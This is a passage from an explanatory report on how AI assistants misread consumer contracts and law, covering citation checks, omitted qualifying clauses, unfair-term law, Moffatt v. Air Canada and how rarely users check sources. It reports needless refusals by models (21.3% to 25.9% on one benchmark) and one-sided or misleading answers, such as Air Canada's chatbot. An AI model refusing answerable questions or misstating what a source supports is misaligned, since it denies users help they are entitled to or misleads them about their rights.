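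The price of checking depends on how much the checker reads. *Peerify* (2026), which tests claims made in reviews of scientific papers, used about 2,200 tokens per claim when software first retrieved the relevant passages, and about 21,000 when the model read the full paper. At GPT-4.1's 2025 price of $2 per million input tokens, checking an answer with ten claims would cost about 4 cents with retrieval and 42 cents without. Retrieval didn't reduce accuracy on any of Peerify's source-based tests, and improved it on one. In a contract, though, the cheaper check would miss any qualifying clause that the software didn't retrieve.

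The evidence on delay comes from outside law, and it is mixed. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes a system that looks up drug information in primary sources. It cost 1.2 to 2.5 cents per question and typically took 14 seconds in its simpler mode and 46 in its more thorough one, compared with 3 to 7 for a model answering directly. In *HALT* (2026), a checker decided when a search system had enough evidence to stop. The checker took up 5% to 7% of the total time, but it prevented enough unnecessary searches to cut the average wait by 14% to 35%. A tenant asking about her notice period could probably tolerate a 46-second wait, but the delay might matter more to a company reviewing thousands of contracts.

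Needless refusals could be a bigger problem than added expense or delay. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a general test of answering from supplied documents, found that when the documents contained enough information, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 21.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 25.9%. On CUAD, however, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly reported 2.5% of existing clauses as absent. The tests measure slightly different things, but a tenfold difference suggests that refusals depend heavily on the task and the instructions, so a developer would have to measure them for each product.

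A model that rarely invents clauses can also miss many real ones. In LegalHalluLens, Llama 3.3 70B invented the fewest clauses of the four models but missed 52.8% of the numeric clauses. Someone who asked it about a liability cap would often have been wrongly told that the contract had none.

The full system in the lease study still chose the wrong kind of response to 34 of the 300 questions. Liang and colleagues do not report how many of these it should have answered and how many it should have held back on. A needless referral might lead a tenant to pay for advice or give up on a valid claim, while an answer given without a decisive fact could lead her to end her lease on the wrong date.

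## How can an accurate quotation mislead?

An accurate quotation can pass a check that it supports the AI's claim and still mislead a customer about her position, because the words that matter most to her may be in another clause, another document or a newer version.

The table below uses the invented broadband contract to show six ways an accurate quotation can mislead. Suppose the provider replaced its terms in March and lengthened the repair period in clause 4.2 from 14 days to 30. Suppose also that under clause 7.3, on repairs, the customer may leave once a speed fault has lasted 21 days. Each row is a separate case.

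| Problem | What the assistant claims | Clause quoted | What the customer doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped exception | You can leave for free if your speed is below the guaranteed minimum | 4.1 | She must report the fault and wait 30 days (clause 4.2) |
| Ignored definition | You can leave for free because you get 60 megabits, not the advertised 100 | 4.1 | The guaranteed minimum is the figure in her order confirmation, which is 50 (clause 1.3) |
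| Overridden clause | The provider has 30 days to repair the fault | 4.2 | Her order confirmation allows 60 days, and it prevails (clause 9.2) |
| Superseded version | The provider has 14 days to repair the fault | 4.2, old terms | The March terms allow 30 days |
| Claim broader than its quote | You can leave for free if your broadband is slow | 4.1 | The right depends on a specific minimum speed |
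| One side of a conflict | The provider has 30 days to repair the fault | 4.2 | Clause 7.3 says 21 days, and nothing in the contract says which prevails |

A checker that sees only the quotation can catch the broad claim, and might suspect that "guaranteed minimum" has a special meaning. It needs more text to catch the other problems. The exception, the definition and the conflicting clause are all in the terms the customer uploaded, so a thorough search could find them. The order confirmation probably isn't there, but the terms do mention it. The March terms are the hardest to find, because the old terms may not mention that the provider later replaced them.

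The harm also depends on which clause the advice omits. A customer who isn't told about clause 7.3 may put up with nine more days of slow broadband, while one who isn't told about clause 4.2 may get a bill for leaving early.

### When the claim goes further than the quote

In their test on clinical guidelines, Zhang and colleagues told the judge to check first whether the quote makes the claim's point at all. If it doesn't, the claim is an unsupported addition. If it does, the claim may still inflate the quote's strength, or inflate its scope by loosening or dropping a condition. For example, "You can leave for free if your broadband is slow" inflates the scope of clause 4.1, but "You can leave for free if you move house" is an addition because it replaces the clause's condition with one the clause doesn't mention.

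An assistant can correct an inflated claim by narrowing it. An addition might still be true, so the assistant should search the contract for another clause that supports it before deleting it.

In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort incorrect scientific citations into nine categories, including changed numbers, over-generalisation and partial evidence. They built a set of 1,453 citations, many of which they or earlier researchers had distorted on purpose, and tested eight models on it. The models had the most trouble with categories that require understanding the passage, such as over-generalisation. But each test item pairs a citing sentence with only one passage of evidence. Apart from a catch-all, no category covers a sentence that describes its passage correctly when another passage negates the point.

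*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a test on American federal court documents, has a similar gap. It scores support as yes or no based on the cited page and doesn't check whether a later decision overruled the cited case. A model could do well on both tests and still make most of the mistakes in the table above.

### "The contract does not say this"

Suppose the customer asks whether she will have to pay for the router if she leaves. The assistant finds nothing about it and answers, "Your contract doesn't charge for the router." The claim matters, but there is no clause to quote, because contracts rarely list the charges they don't impose. An assistant that has to quote something might choose clause 4.1, which lets her leave "free of charge", and so wrongly suggest that the contract promises she won't have to pay for the router.

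Occasionally a clause can show that something is absent from a contract. If the contract limits the customer's charges to those in a schedule, the assistant can quote that sentence and show the whole schedule. Otherwise, the evidence has to be a record of the search. It would list the documents and versions the assistant had, and any documents they refer to that it didn't have. It would also state whether the assistant read everything or only retrieved passages, what it looked for (a router charge might appear under "equipment" or "non-return fee"), and which clauses were the closest matches. The assistant should then claim only what that record supports: "I found no charge for the router in the terms you uploaded, but they refer to a price list that I haven't seen."

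How far the customer should trust this answer depends partly on how common such clauses are. Take a model that misses 7% of the clauses that exist, about the rate for GPT-4.1 on the CUAD contracts, and correctly reports 90% of real absences. When it says that a clause is absent, the chance that the clause is there after all is:

- If 30% of such contracts contain the clause: (0.3 × 0.07) ÷ (0.3 × 0.07 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 3%
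- If 90% of such contracts contain it: (0.9 × 0.07) ÷ (0.9 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 41%

The 90% figures are made up, but the pattern is general. A model that finds no early termination fee in a broadband contract should search again, because most such contracts have one.

There is little direct evidence on how well contract assistants handle questions that the contract doesn't answer. Hany and colleagues included two questions whose answers were in none of their documents. The search-based systems tied with the system that read everything on both questions, but the judge also records a tie when two answers are equally wrong. Even when an assistant shows that a contract has no clause on a point, that may not settle the customer's question, because the law can fill the gap.

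### Legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop treating legal hallucination mainly as a matter of false facts or fake citations, and propose testing for "legal warrant", meaning that the law licenses the claim in the user's situation. They write it as a relation W(c, a, k) between a consequential claim c, an authority a and a context k. The context includes the jurisdiction, the date, the stage of the proceedings and the type of user. The authority can be a "marked absence of authority", so the framework also covers claims that have nothing to cite.

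A claim is warranted only if the authority cited for it exists, supports the claim, applies in the context, is current on the relevant date and has the legal status that the assistant gives it. For example, a blog post about a statute might state the rule correctly, but an assistant shouldn't present the post as binding law.

A quotation's support for a claim gets one of seven labels. Taranukhin and Shwartz designed the labels for statutes and cases, but the labels work fairly well for the broadband contract too.

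| Label | Meaning | Broadband example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The source states the claim, and the user's facts meet its conditions | "Your order confirmation prevails over these terms if they conflict", citing clause 9.2 |
| Inferential | The source supports the claim through a stated step, such as a definition | "Your guaranteed minimum is 50 megabits", citing clause 1.3 and the figure in the order confirmation |
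| Partial | The source supports a narrower claim, or only one element of it | "You can leave for free", citing clause 4.1 |
| Contradiction | The source refutes the claim | "You can leave the day you report the fault", citing clause 4.2 |
| No address | The source is on the topic but silent on the claim | "You must return the router", citing clause 4.1 |
| Out of scope | The source doesn't apply, for instance because of its date | "The provider has 14 days", citing the old terms |
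| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none settles the matter | "The provider has 30 days", citing clause 4.2 when clause 7.3 says 21 |

The paper's main example is an appeal deadline. Someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An assistant answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer could still pass several citation checks, because the cited rule exists, is about appeal deadlines, and supports the narrower statement that the ordinary limit is 30 days. The same answer and citation would have been right if the opponent had been a private company.

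An error that makes the deadline seem shorter could lead someone who asks on day 40 to give up an appeal that they still have time to make. Someone who asks before the shorter deadline may simply file early.

The framework separately scores what the assistant does with its evidence. The assistant can answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn, abstain or correct a false assumption, and a good response often combines several of these. Refusing to answer can also be a failure. An assistant that only tells the veteran to see a lawyer fails this part of the scoring, because it could have explained the 30-day and 60-day rules.

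To test the labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote 18 short outputs by hand, three for each of six questions, and drew 42 claim-authority pairs from them. All 18 were on topic, and none named a made-up source. Five of the six answers that simply applied a default rule lacked warrant, and all six broad refusals failed as responses. The six outputs that narrowed their claims passed every check. The pilot shows that people can apply the labels separately, but it doesn't show how often real assistants make such errors, because the two researchers wrote the outputs to produce these contrasts and didn't use a deployed model.

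Two of the five objections that Taranukhin and Shwartz consider concern existing safeguards. The first is that LegalHalBench and CitaLaw already test legal citations. Taranukhin and Shwartz reply that those tests cover important parts of warrant but don't record the date, jurisdiction and status of the source for every claim. The second is that retrieval solves the problem by giving the model real legal text. They answer that having the text doesn't prove that it justifies the claim, especially if the search left out an exception.

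A third objection is that lawyers disagree too much for the labels to be reliable. The proposed solution is to record the disagreement, give a model credit for pointing it out and penalise it for presenting one side as settled law. That fits the conflict between clauses 4.2 and 7.3, where an honest answer would give both periods.

The paper estimates that a first test with 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, and suggests starting with narrow topics and reusing records of legal sources. This plan suits a benchmark better than contract advice, because every lease may have its own qualifying clauses and no expert will spend half an hour labelling each tenant's question. The paper concedes the last objection, that its pilot is small and artificial, and proposes testing several real systems next. It also accepts that the case for using warrant labels would be weaker if they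 rarely changed the results of existing tests.

### Right answers with missing grounds

An answer can be correct even when the reasoning behind it skips a condition. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when models apply written rules to a case. In its opening example, two responses correctly reject a claim. One relies on a missed deadline and overlooks a waiver that excused the delay. The other notices the waiver and rejects the claim as not covered. A user who saw only the verdict couldn't tell the responses apart, but the first one's reasoning would give the wrong answer for a late customer who has a waiver and is covered.

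The tasks involved policies, contracts, administrative rules and basketball transactions. Six models produced 86,784 responses. Another model extracted the grounds stated in each response, and a program compared them with a reference list of the required rules, conditions and evidence. On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete grounds, and the rate for individual models ranged from 24.8% to 76.7%.

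Zhao and colleagues then tested whether 18 existing evaluators, 15 of them language models acting as judges, could tell complete grounds from incomplete ones when the answer was correct. Given a random response with complete grounds and a random one with incomplete grounds, the best evaluator scored the complete one higher 57.26% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One judge, Llama 3.1 70B, accepted 98% of the complete responses but caught only 10% of the incomplete ones.

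The results for contracts were somewhat better. Three legal professionals reviewed a sample and labeled the grounds incomplete for about 29% of the correct contract answers. The best existing evaluator scored about 68% on the contract task. The contracts were non-disclosure agreements from ContractNLI, and the test set included only 21 contract cases.

A response marked "incomplete" can still be correct. If a customer hasn't reported the fault, she has no right to leave under clause 4.1 whatever her speed, so a response that stops there has given a sufficient reason. The benchmark would still mark it incomplete if the reference also required a finding about her speed. The benchmark also grades the model's written reasoning, which may differ from the explanation a user would see. All six models that produced the responses have open weights, and the strongest commercial models might do better.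 The 40.2% therefore doesn't estimate how often contract advice misleads people, but the evaluators' low scores are a warning against relying on an ordinary AI judge to notice what an answer left out.

### When the evidence points both ways

A model can also see evidence on both sides and report only one. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave models claims from a fact-checking dataset, along with evidence collected by people. The models could label each claim supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models labelled the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 96%.

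The dataset labelled 150 claims as conflicting. The panel, which decided by majority vote, chose one side on 18.7% of them. Four newer models, working individually, did so on between 21.3% (Mistral Small 4) and 48.0% (gpt-oss-120b). These rates were measured with instructions that described the conflicting label in detail, gave three examples of it and told the models not to label such cases "refuted". With a neutral description of the four labels, all four models chose one side on about 59% to 64%.

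The panel had nearly the same problem when evidence was missing. It classified 6 of 35 claims as supported or refuted although the dataset labeled the evidence insufficient. A contract assistant with this problem might give a definite answer when an order confirmation is missing, just as it might when two clauses conflict.

The biggest weakness of the study is its labels. Xu planned an independent review but completed only a trial round, in which two people labelled 20 claims. They agreed on 10 and never both labelled the same claim a conflict. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be reasonable judgements that one side was stronger. The study also used general claims about news and politics, whereas contracts often contain rules for resolving conflicts, such as clause 9.2. An assistant that picks one side may be doing what the contract requires. It makes a mistake if it picks a side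 without such a rule, or doesn't tell the customer there was a choice.

### How the law handles selective quotation

Courts dealt with selective quotation long before AI. One response is to read a contract as a whole, as in Wood v. Capita, so a customer gains nothing by quoting clause 4.1 to a judge without clause 4.2. This protects people once a dispute reaches court, but an adviser can still show a client one clause without the other before then.

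Under Rule 106 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, often called the rule of completeness, if a party introduces part of a statement, the opponent may require the introduction, at that time, of any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness the court should consider with it. Since December 2023, the rule has also covered unrecorded oral statements and let the opponent complete a statement with words that would otherwise be inadmissible hearsay. The drafters' reasons for the rule were that words out of context can mislead and that a correction later in the trial may come too late to repair the impression.

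The problem arose in the Supreme Court case Beech Aircraft v. Rainey (1988). A navy flight instructor had died in a crash, and her husband, also a navy pilot, wrote a letter arguing that the aircraft had probably lost power. At trial, the defence asked him about passages that seemed to suggest pilot error, but the judge stopped the husband's lawyer from asking about the letter's main conclusion. The Supreme Court held, under the general rules on relevance, that the judge should have allowed the question.

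Rule 106 suggests that a contract assistant should show the repair condition in clause 4.2 next to the right to leave, not in a list of caveats at the end. The rule requires only what fairness demands, not the entire document, so the assistant could show clause 4.2 and leave out clause 12, on liability. However, Rule 106 depends on an opponent who knows the rest of the statement. The broadband customer has no such opponent, so software would have to find the missing text.

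### Would a search for qualifying clauses help?

One remedy is to search the contract, before the customer sees the answer, for anything that limits the quoted clause. Hany and colleagues tested related methods on business agreements and amendments, using 18 questions answerable from the documents. Their baseline gave the model all the text. A cheaper system searched for similar passages, reranked them and kept ten. The judge found it as good as the baseline on 16 questions and worse on two, both of which drew on several cross-referenced clauses. Another version, in which a model used an index that recorded cross-references and defined terms, tied with the baseline on all 18. This supports storing the links between clauses, but the test was small, and the researchers work for the company that sells the system.

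In *CRAwLeR*, Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) built a harder test from Danish and Polish legal texts. In one example, a passage says that costs incurred by the police "shall be reimbursed in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". Paragraph 4(1) describes cases in which an officer fails to complete training through their own fault. A search for that situation may miss the reimbursement passage, which never mentions training. The best system put the right passage among its first ten results for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. Low scores were expected because the researchers had removed questions that an ordinary search could answer. About a fifth of the questions they sampled were also flawed.

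Adding the text of cross-references to each passage before the search seems to help only a little. On one legal benchmark, *StrucChunk* (2026) reports a gain of 2.3% on questions that involve cross-references and a loss of 1.8% on plain ones, compared with another method that follows the document's structure.

These studies test whether software can find what it needs to answer a question, but not whether it finds every clause that limits the answer.

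The assistant can read a short consumer contract in full instead of searching it. That removes the risk of not retrieving clause 4.2, but the model still has to notice and mention it. In the contract part of RGDT-Bench, the share of responses with complete grounds fell by about five points on average when the models received longer excerpts instead of only the relevant passages. Telling the models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence helped only slightly, reducing the share of correct answers with incomplete grounds by less than two points across all the tasks.

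### Would a second reader help?

Another remedy is to have a second model search the contract for text that limits or contradicts the answer. None of these studies tried this on contracts, but Xu's experiments come fairly close. When a model had chosen one side of a conflict, Xu asked the same model in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two of the four models answered reliably enough for Xu to use the results. They reported the conflict in about two thirds of those cases. Among the one-sided claims they had originally judged correctly, one model wrongly reported a conflict in about 8% and the other in about 12%. So a separate question can bring out contrary evidence that a model left out of its verdict.

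The models had less success using that evidence to change their verdicts. When they listed the evidence on each side before giving a verdict, they corrected at most about half of their one-sided verdicts. GPT-5.6 Terra also reported more conflicts that weren't there, raising its false-alarm rate from 9% to 20%. In another variant, a claim was labelled conflicting if any one of the panel's three models judged it so. The panel then chose one side on 10.0% of the conflicting claims, down from 18.7%, but its accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 67%.

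A contract assistant could avoid some of this trade-off by showing the clause that the second reader found without basing the answer on it. A false alarm would then take the customer a minute to read. Too many false alarms would make the important conditions hard to find, though, and a nervous customer might give up a right because of a clause that doesn't affect it.

Training the second reader for the job may also help. Zhao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on their own labels for complete and incomplete grounds. Among correct answers, it scored 69%, compared with 57% for the best existing evaluator, but it caught only about a third of those with incomplete grounds. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) deals with news previews whose headline and picture mislead by omission. The open models it tested often failed to compare the preview with the full article. A model with 8 billion parameters,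 trained to contrast what a reader would conclude from each, matched or beat one with 235 billion. A contract checker could similarly compare the impression left by clause 4.1 alone with the one left by the whole contract.

The second reader should probably be a different model from the one that wrote the answer, since Yadav and Gurugubelli's single-model checking system removed almost no errors about the content of real clauses. To test this, lawyers could mark every clause that limits a tenant's rights in a set of ordinary leases. Researchers could then count how many of those clauses a second reader finds and how many harmless clauses it flags.

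## Why is quoting the contract not enough for a consumer?

Suppose the broadband provider's engineer carelessly leaves a cable across the customer's stairs, and she trips over it and breaks her wrist. When she asks whether she can claim compensation, the assistant answers, "No, your contract rules that out", and quotes clause 12 in full, "The provider excludes all liability." The quotation is exact, and no other clause limits the exclusion. The answer is still wrong, because a business in the UK cannot exclude liability for an injury that its negligence causes.

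The rule that overrides clause 12 is in an Act of Parliament, which the customer didn't upload. An assistant that works only from the contract will miss that rule and give a wrong answer that looks well sourced.

### What makes a term unfair?

The broken wrist falls under section 65 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, which prevents a business from using a consumer contract to exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. A customer does not accept the risk merely by agreeing to such a clause. She would have to show that the engineer was negligent, but nobody would have to decide whether clause 12 is fair.

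Most other terms do need a fairness test. Under the European Union's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (EUR-Lex, 1993), a term is unfair if it causes "a significant imbalance" between the two sides' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment and "contrary to the requirement of good faith". The test applies to terms that the parties did not negotiate individually, which covers most standard consumer contracts. A court must consider all the contract's other terms and the circumstances when the parties made it. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract stays in force if it can work without that term.

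An annex lists 17 kinds of term that may be unfair, including a disproportionately high charge for breaking the contract and an unreasonably early deadline for stopping an automatic renewal. The list is only indicative, so a term on it can still be fair.

Section 62 of the UK Act has nearly the same test, but it also covers negotiated terms. It still lets the consumer rely on an unfair term. Neither law lets a court use the test to judge whether the price is too high for what the consumer gets, as long as the wording is plain. In the UK, the price term must also be prominent enough for an average consumer to be aware of it.

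Suppose the customer was not injured but wants compensation for a month of bad service. Clause 12 resembles an item in the EU annex, which covers terms that inappropriately exclude a consumer's rights when the supplier performs badly. An assistant could reasonably say that clause 12 may not bind her. To say more, it would need to read section 57 of the UK Act, which deals separately with exclusions of liability in contracts for services.

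Statutes have exceptions too, and an assistant can leave them out. Under section 66, the ban in section 65 does not apply to a contract so far as it creates or transfers an interest in land, as a lease can. If a tenant falls on a broken stair and the assistant quotes only section 65, it repeats the mistake of quoting clause 4.1 without clause 4.2. The assistant would have to look for the tenant's protection elsewhere in the law.

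The law can also help where a contract is unclear, because section 69 gives an ambiguous term the meaning most favourable to the consumer. The rule doesn't mention conflicting terms, but it gives the customer a decent argument that the 21-day repair period in clause 7.3 applies rather than the 30 days in clause 4.2.

A consumer may not have to pay a fee even if the contract states it clearly. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, lists unfair exit charges among its priorities for 2026–27 (Lewis Silkin, *CMA reiterates that it will get tough on unfair terms in contracts*, 2026). When the CMA (2026) consulted on new guidance, it noted that the underlying law had not changed since 2015. It published the final guidance in July (A&O Shearman, *UK CMA publishes updated guidance on unfair contract terms*, 2026).

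### How common are clauses that don't bind anyone?

Meirav Furth-Matzkin, a legal scholar, compared 70 residential leases from the Boston area with Massachusetts law in *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2017). According to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, 51 of the leases (73%) had at least one unenforceable clause and 65 (93%) had at least one misleading one. Many clauses made the tenant responsible for repairs that the law requires the landlord to do. The leases came from landlords, agents and tenants, and the tenants were mostly students, so the sample may not represent the whole city.

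*Leases as Forms*, a much larger study by Hoffman and Strezhnev, found the same problem in Philadelphia. It covered about 170,000 leases that landlords had filed in eviction cases between 2005 and 2019. More than half of the leases not under housing subsidy rules had at least one unenforceable term. Such terms became more common over time, partly because landlords increasingly used the same standard forms. Leases that never led to an eviction case might differ. But a language model that has learned what leases usually contain has probably learned some of these clauses too, and may treat them as normal.

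*Deterring Unenforceable Terms* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) explains why businesses keep unenforceable terms in their contracts. American courts generally only refuse to enforce the term, so the business is no worse off than if it had left the term out, and the term may have deterred other customers from going to court. Some businesses have kept liability waivers in their contracts even after a court held those exact waivers unenforceable. British businesses now run a greater risk because a 2024 Act gave the CMA direct power to enforce the rules on unfair terms (CMA, *Summary of responses*).

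### What do tenants do when they read one?

Furth-Matzkin also surveyed 279 Massachusetts tenants. Almost half consulted only the lease to learn about their rights, according to Jotwell, and just 3% had threatened legal action. Tenants who rely on the lease alone could easily assume that a void clause is binding.

She then tested this directly in three experiments, reported in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2019). Massachusetts residents read and signed a lease for an imaginary flat. In some leases the landlord accepted liability for negligence, in others the landlord disclaimed it (which Massachusetts law forbids), and the rest didn't mention it. The participants then imagined that they had reported a leaking roof and that rain came through two months later and ruined their television. A repair would cost $200.

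In the first experiment, 397 people said what they would do. In the second, 105 people could search the web and earn a $2 bonus for working out whether the landlord had to pay. In the third, a random half of the 405 participants learned that the law makes landlords responsible for such damage whatever the lease says.

| Response | Lease accepts liability | Lease is silent | Lease has the void disclaimer |
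|---|---|---|---|
| Would simply pay for the damage (experiment 1) | 2% | 16% | 23% |
| Believed the landlord had to pay (experiment 2) | 89% | 72% | 32% |
| Believed this after searching the web (experiment 2) | 87% | 73% | 52% |
| Would simply pay, without legal information (experiment 3) | 3% | 13% | 22% |
| Would simply pay, with legal information (experiment 3) | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The void disclaimer also discouraged people from looking further. In the second experiment, 91% of those with a silent lease searched the web, compared with 57% of those whose lease contained the disclaimer. Nearly half of the people who searched after reading the disclaimer still got the answer wrong, though that figure comes from only about 20 people.

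The third experiment is the most relevant to AI advice. Telling people the law cut the share who would give up from 22% to 5% and raised the share who thought they would probably win in court from 25% to 74%. An assistant that quotes only the disclaimer leaves the tenant about as misinformed as the lease did, and may make her more confident in the wrong answer. It would do better to state the law than to suggest she look it up.

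The participants made hypothetical decisions about a television, and they received a short, correct and definite statement of the law, which an assistant can't always give. Furth-Matzkin cites an experiment by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan in which people remained reluctant to pursue a claim even when told that the clause was legally questionable. "Clause 12 may not bind you" could therefore help the broadband customer less than "clause 12 cannot stop you claiming for your wrist".

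The third experiment did repeat the main result of the first with new participants, and research on employees suggests a similar effect. Wilf-Townsend describes a survey of more than 11,000 American workers about noncompete clauses, which restrict people from leaving to work for a competitor. About 40% of workers with such a clause said it was a factor in their turning down a competitor's job offer. The share was about the same in states where courts won't enforce these clauses.

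### What if the assistant has the law but not the contract?

The British consumer group Which? tested six AI tools and published the results in November 2025. In September, its researchers had asked 40 questions about money, law, health, and consumer rights and travel. Its experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included whether the tool gave suitable warnings. The combined scores out of 100 were:

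| Tool | Score |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 |
| Google's AI Overviews | 70 |
| Google Gemini | 69 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 |
| ChatGPT | 64 |
| Meta AI | 55 |

Accuracy was one of the five qualities scored, so a score of 71 doesn't mean that 71% of the answers were right. The AI Overviews score covers only the 28 questions for which Google showed an overview. The companies have since updated their tools, so the individual mistakes are now more useful than the ranking.

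One question was "What are my rights if broadband speeds are below promised?" The right to leave without penalty comes from Ofcom's voluntary code, so it depends on whether the provider has signed up. ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Meta AI all missed this. AI Overviews and Meta AI also claimed that a customer could leave any contract without penalty. Someone who believed them could cancel with a provider outside the code and be charged for leaving early.

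This error is the opposite of the one about clause 12. The tools described a general rule without knowing what the customer's provider had agreed to, which her contract could have shown. If her terms have no clause like BT's 10g, the assistant has a reason to check whether her provider signed.

Which? also asked about a builder who does a bad job or keeps a deposit, and Gemini advised withholding money. Which? advises against this because it can leave the dispute deadlocked and may put the customer in breach of contract, weakening her legal position. Whether she would be in breach depends partly on the payment terms she agreed with the builder, which Gemini hadn't seen and could have asked for before giving such risky advice.

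Showing sources didn't prevent such mistakes. Copilot's answer to a travel question listed Which? as a source but ignored its advice and relied on other research. Microsoft replied that Copilot's answers include links to sources, and OpenAI recommended ChatGPT's search tool because it provides links to sources.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian tribunal has considered whether a link to the correct rule can make up for a wrong answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests after travel.

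Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and that the customer, Moffatt, could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. Because Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

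The chatbot's answer would have satisfied a rule that required only a link to a source. The link worked and led to the airline's own policy, probably the page a careful person would have chosen. Comparing the answer with that page would have exposed the contradiction, but the airline left that to a customer who had just lost a relative. A rule that accepts a link should therefore also require the company to check that the linked page supports the answer.

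Air Canada's other defence relied on its tariff, the document containing its contract terms. The airline described those terms but never produced the relevant part of the tariff. The tribunal held that a party cannot prove a contractual defence merely by asserting what the contract's terms are, so in effect it expected the airline to show the clause behind its claim.

The case was a small claim about an airline's chatbot describing the airline's own fares. The tribunal based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with its customer, so the decision doesn't settle who is liable when ChatGPT misreads someone's lease. The CMA has also put responsibility for retailers' AI agents on the business, according to Downes in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*.

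The companies behind general assistants try to limit their responsibility by contract. For *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read the November 2025 consumer terms of six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None promised accuracy, and all disclaimed warranties. The researchers consider the terms potentially unfair under EU consumer law, though no court made that assessment. If a user asked one of these assistants whether she could claim for bad advice, an exact quotation from its terms might mislead her in the same way as clause 12.

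### An answer that uses both sources

An assistant advising a consumer needs her contract, to establish what the parties agreed, and the law that governs it, to establish how far that agreement binds her. Suppose the broadband customer asks, "My broadband has been slow for weeks, and I broke my wrist on the engineer's cable. Can I claim compensation?" A good answer might read:

> You may be able to claim for your wrist injury. Clause 12 reads, "The provider excludes all liability", but a business cannot exclude liability for personal injury caused by negligence (Consumer Rights Act 2015, section 65). You would need to show that the engineer was careless. Clause 12 may not prevent a claim for the poor service either, because an unfair term does not bind a consumer (section 62). I can't be certain of that, because it depends on the whole contract and I would need to check the separate rules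 for services (section 57). I have assumed that UK law applies and that you signed the contract on or after 1 October 2015.

The legal citations need the date and the country because the same clause can have a different effect elsewhere. The answer also separates the certain claim about her wrist from the uncertain one about the service. If it had put both under "clause 12 may be unfair", she might have given up the claim about her wrist, which is the stronger one.

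This answer could fail a support check that uses only the contract. "You may be able to claim for your wrist" appears to contradict clause 12 when checked against it alone, so the software might withhold it and release the wrong answer instead. Section 65 isn't enough by itself either, because it doesn't mention this provider or its terms. The checker has to consider the clause, the statute and the facts the customer gave together.

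Existing tests rarely require an assistant to use both the contract and the law that governs it. The tenancy study by Liang and colleagues included the law but no individual leases, while CUAD and ContractNLI contain contracts without the governing law. A useful test would include valid clauses that look harsh as well as void ones, because an assistant can also dismiss a clause that binds the customer. If it wrongly tells her that her early termination fee is unfair, she may cancel, refuse to pay and end up in debt.

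## Do people check the sources they are given?

Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt a wrong answer that linked to the correct rule, and he relied on the answer. In experiments, most people similarly rely on answers without checking most of the citations.

### How often do people look?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the participant, answers came with zero, one or five citations, each shown as a small number. Moving the mouse over a number brought up the source's web address, which counted as checking. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.77%). Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 (42%) checked at least once. Both figures probably overstate real checking, since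 seeing a web address doesn't mean reading the page.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, observed 12 undergraduates using nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They told the students to judge whether each answer was accurate but didn't mention the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over and clicking on references, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, and the researchers call the study preliminary, but the low rates fit the results of the larger experiment.

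People describe themselves as more careful than this. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, and only 14 people said they always did. Both findings can be true, because someone who checks one answer in ten does verify some of the time. But a tenant who checks that rarely will catch a mistake about her notice period only if she happens to check that answer.

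### Do citations make an answer more believable?

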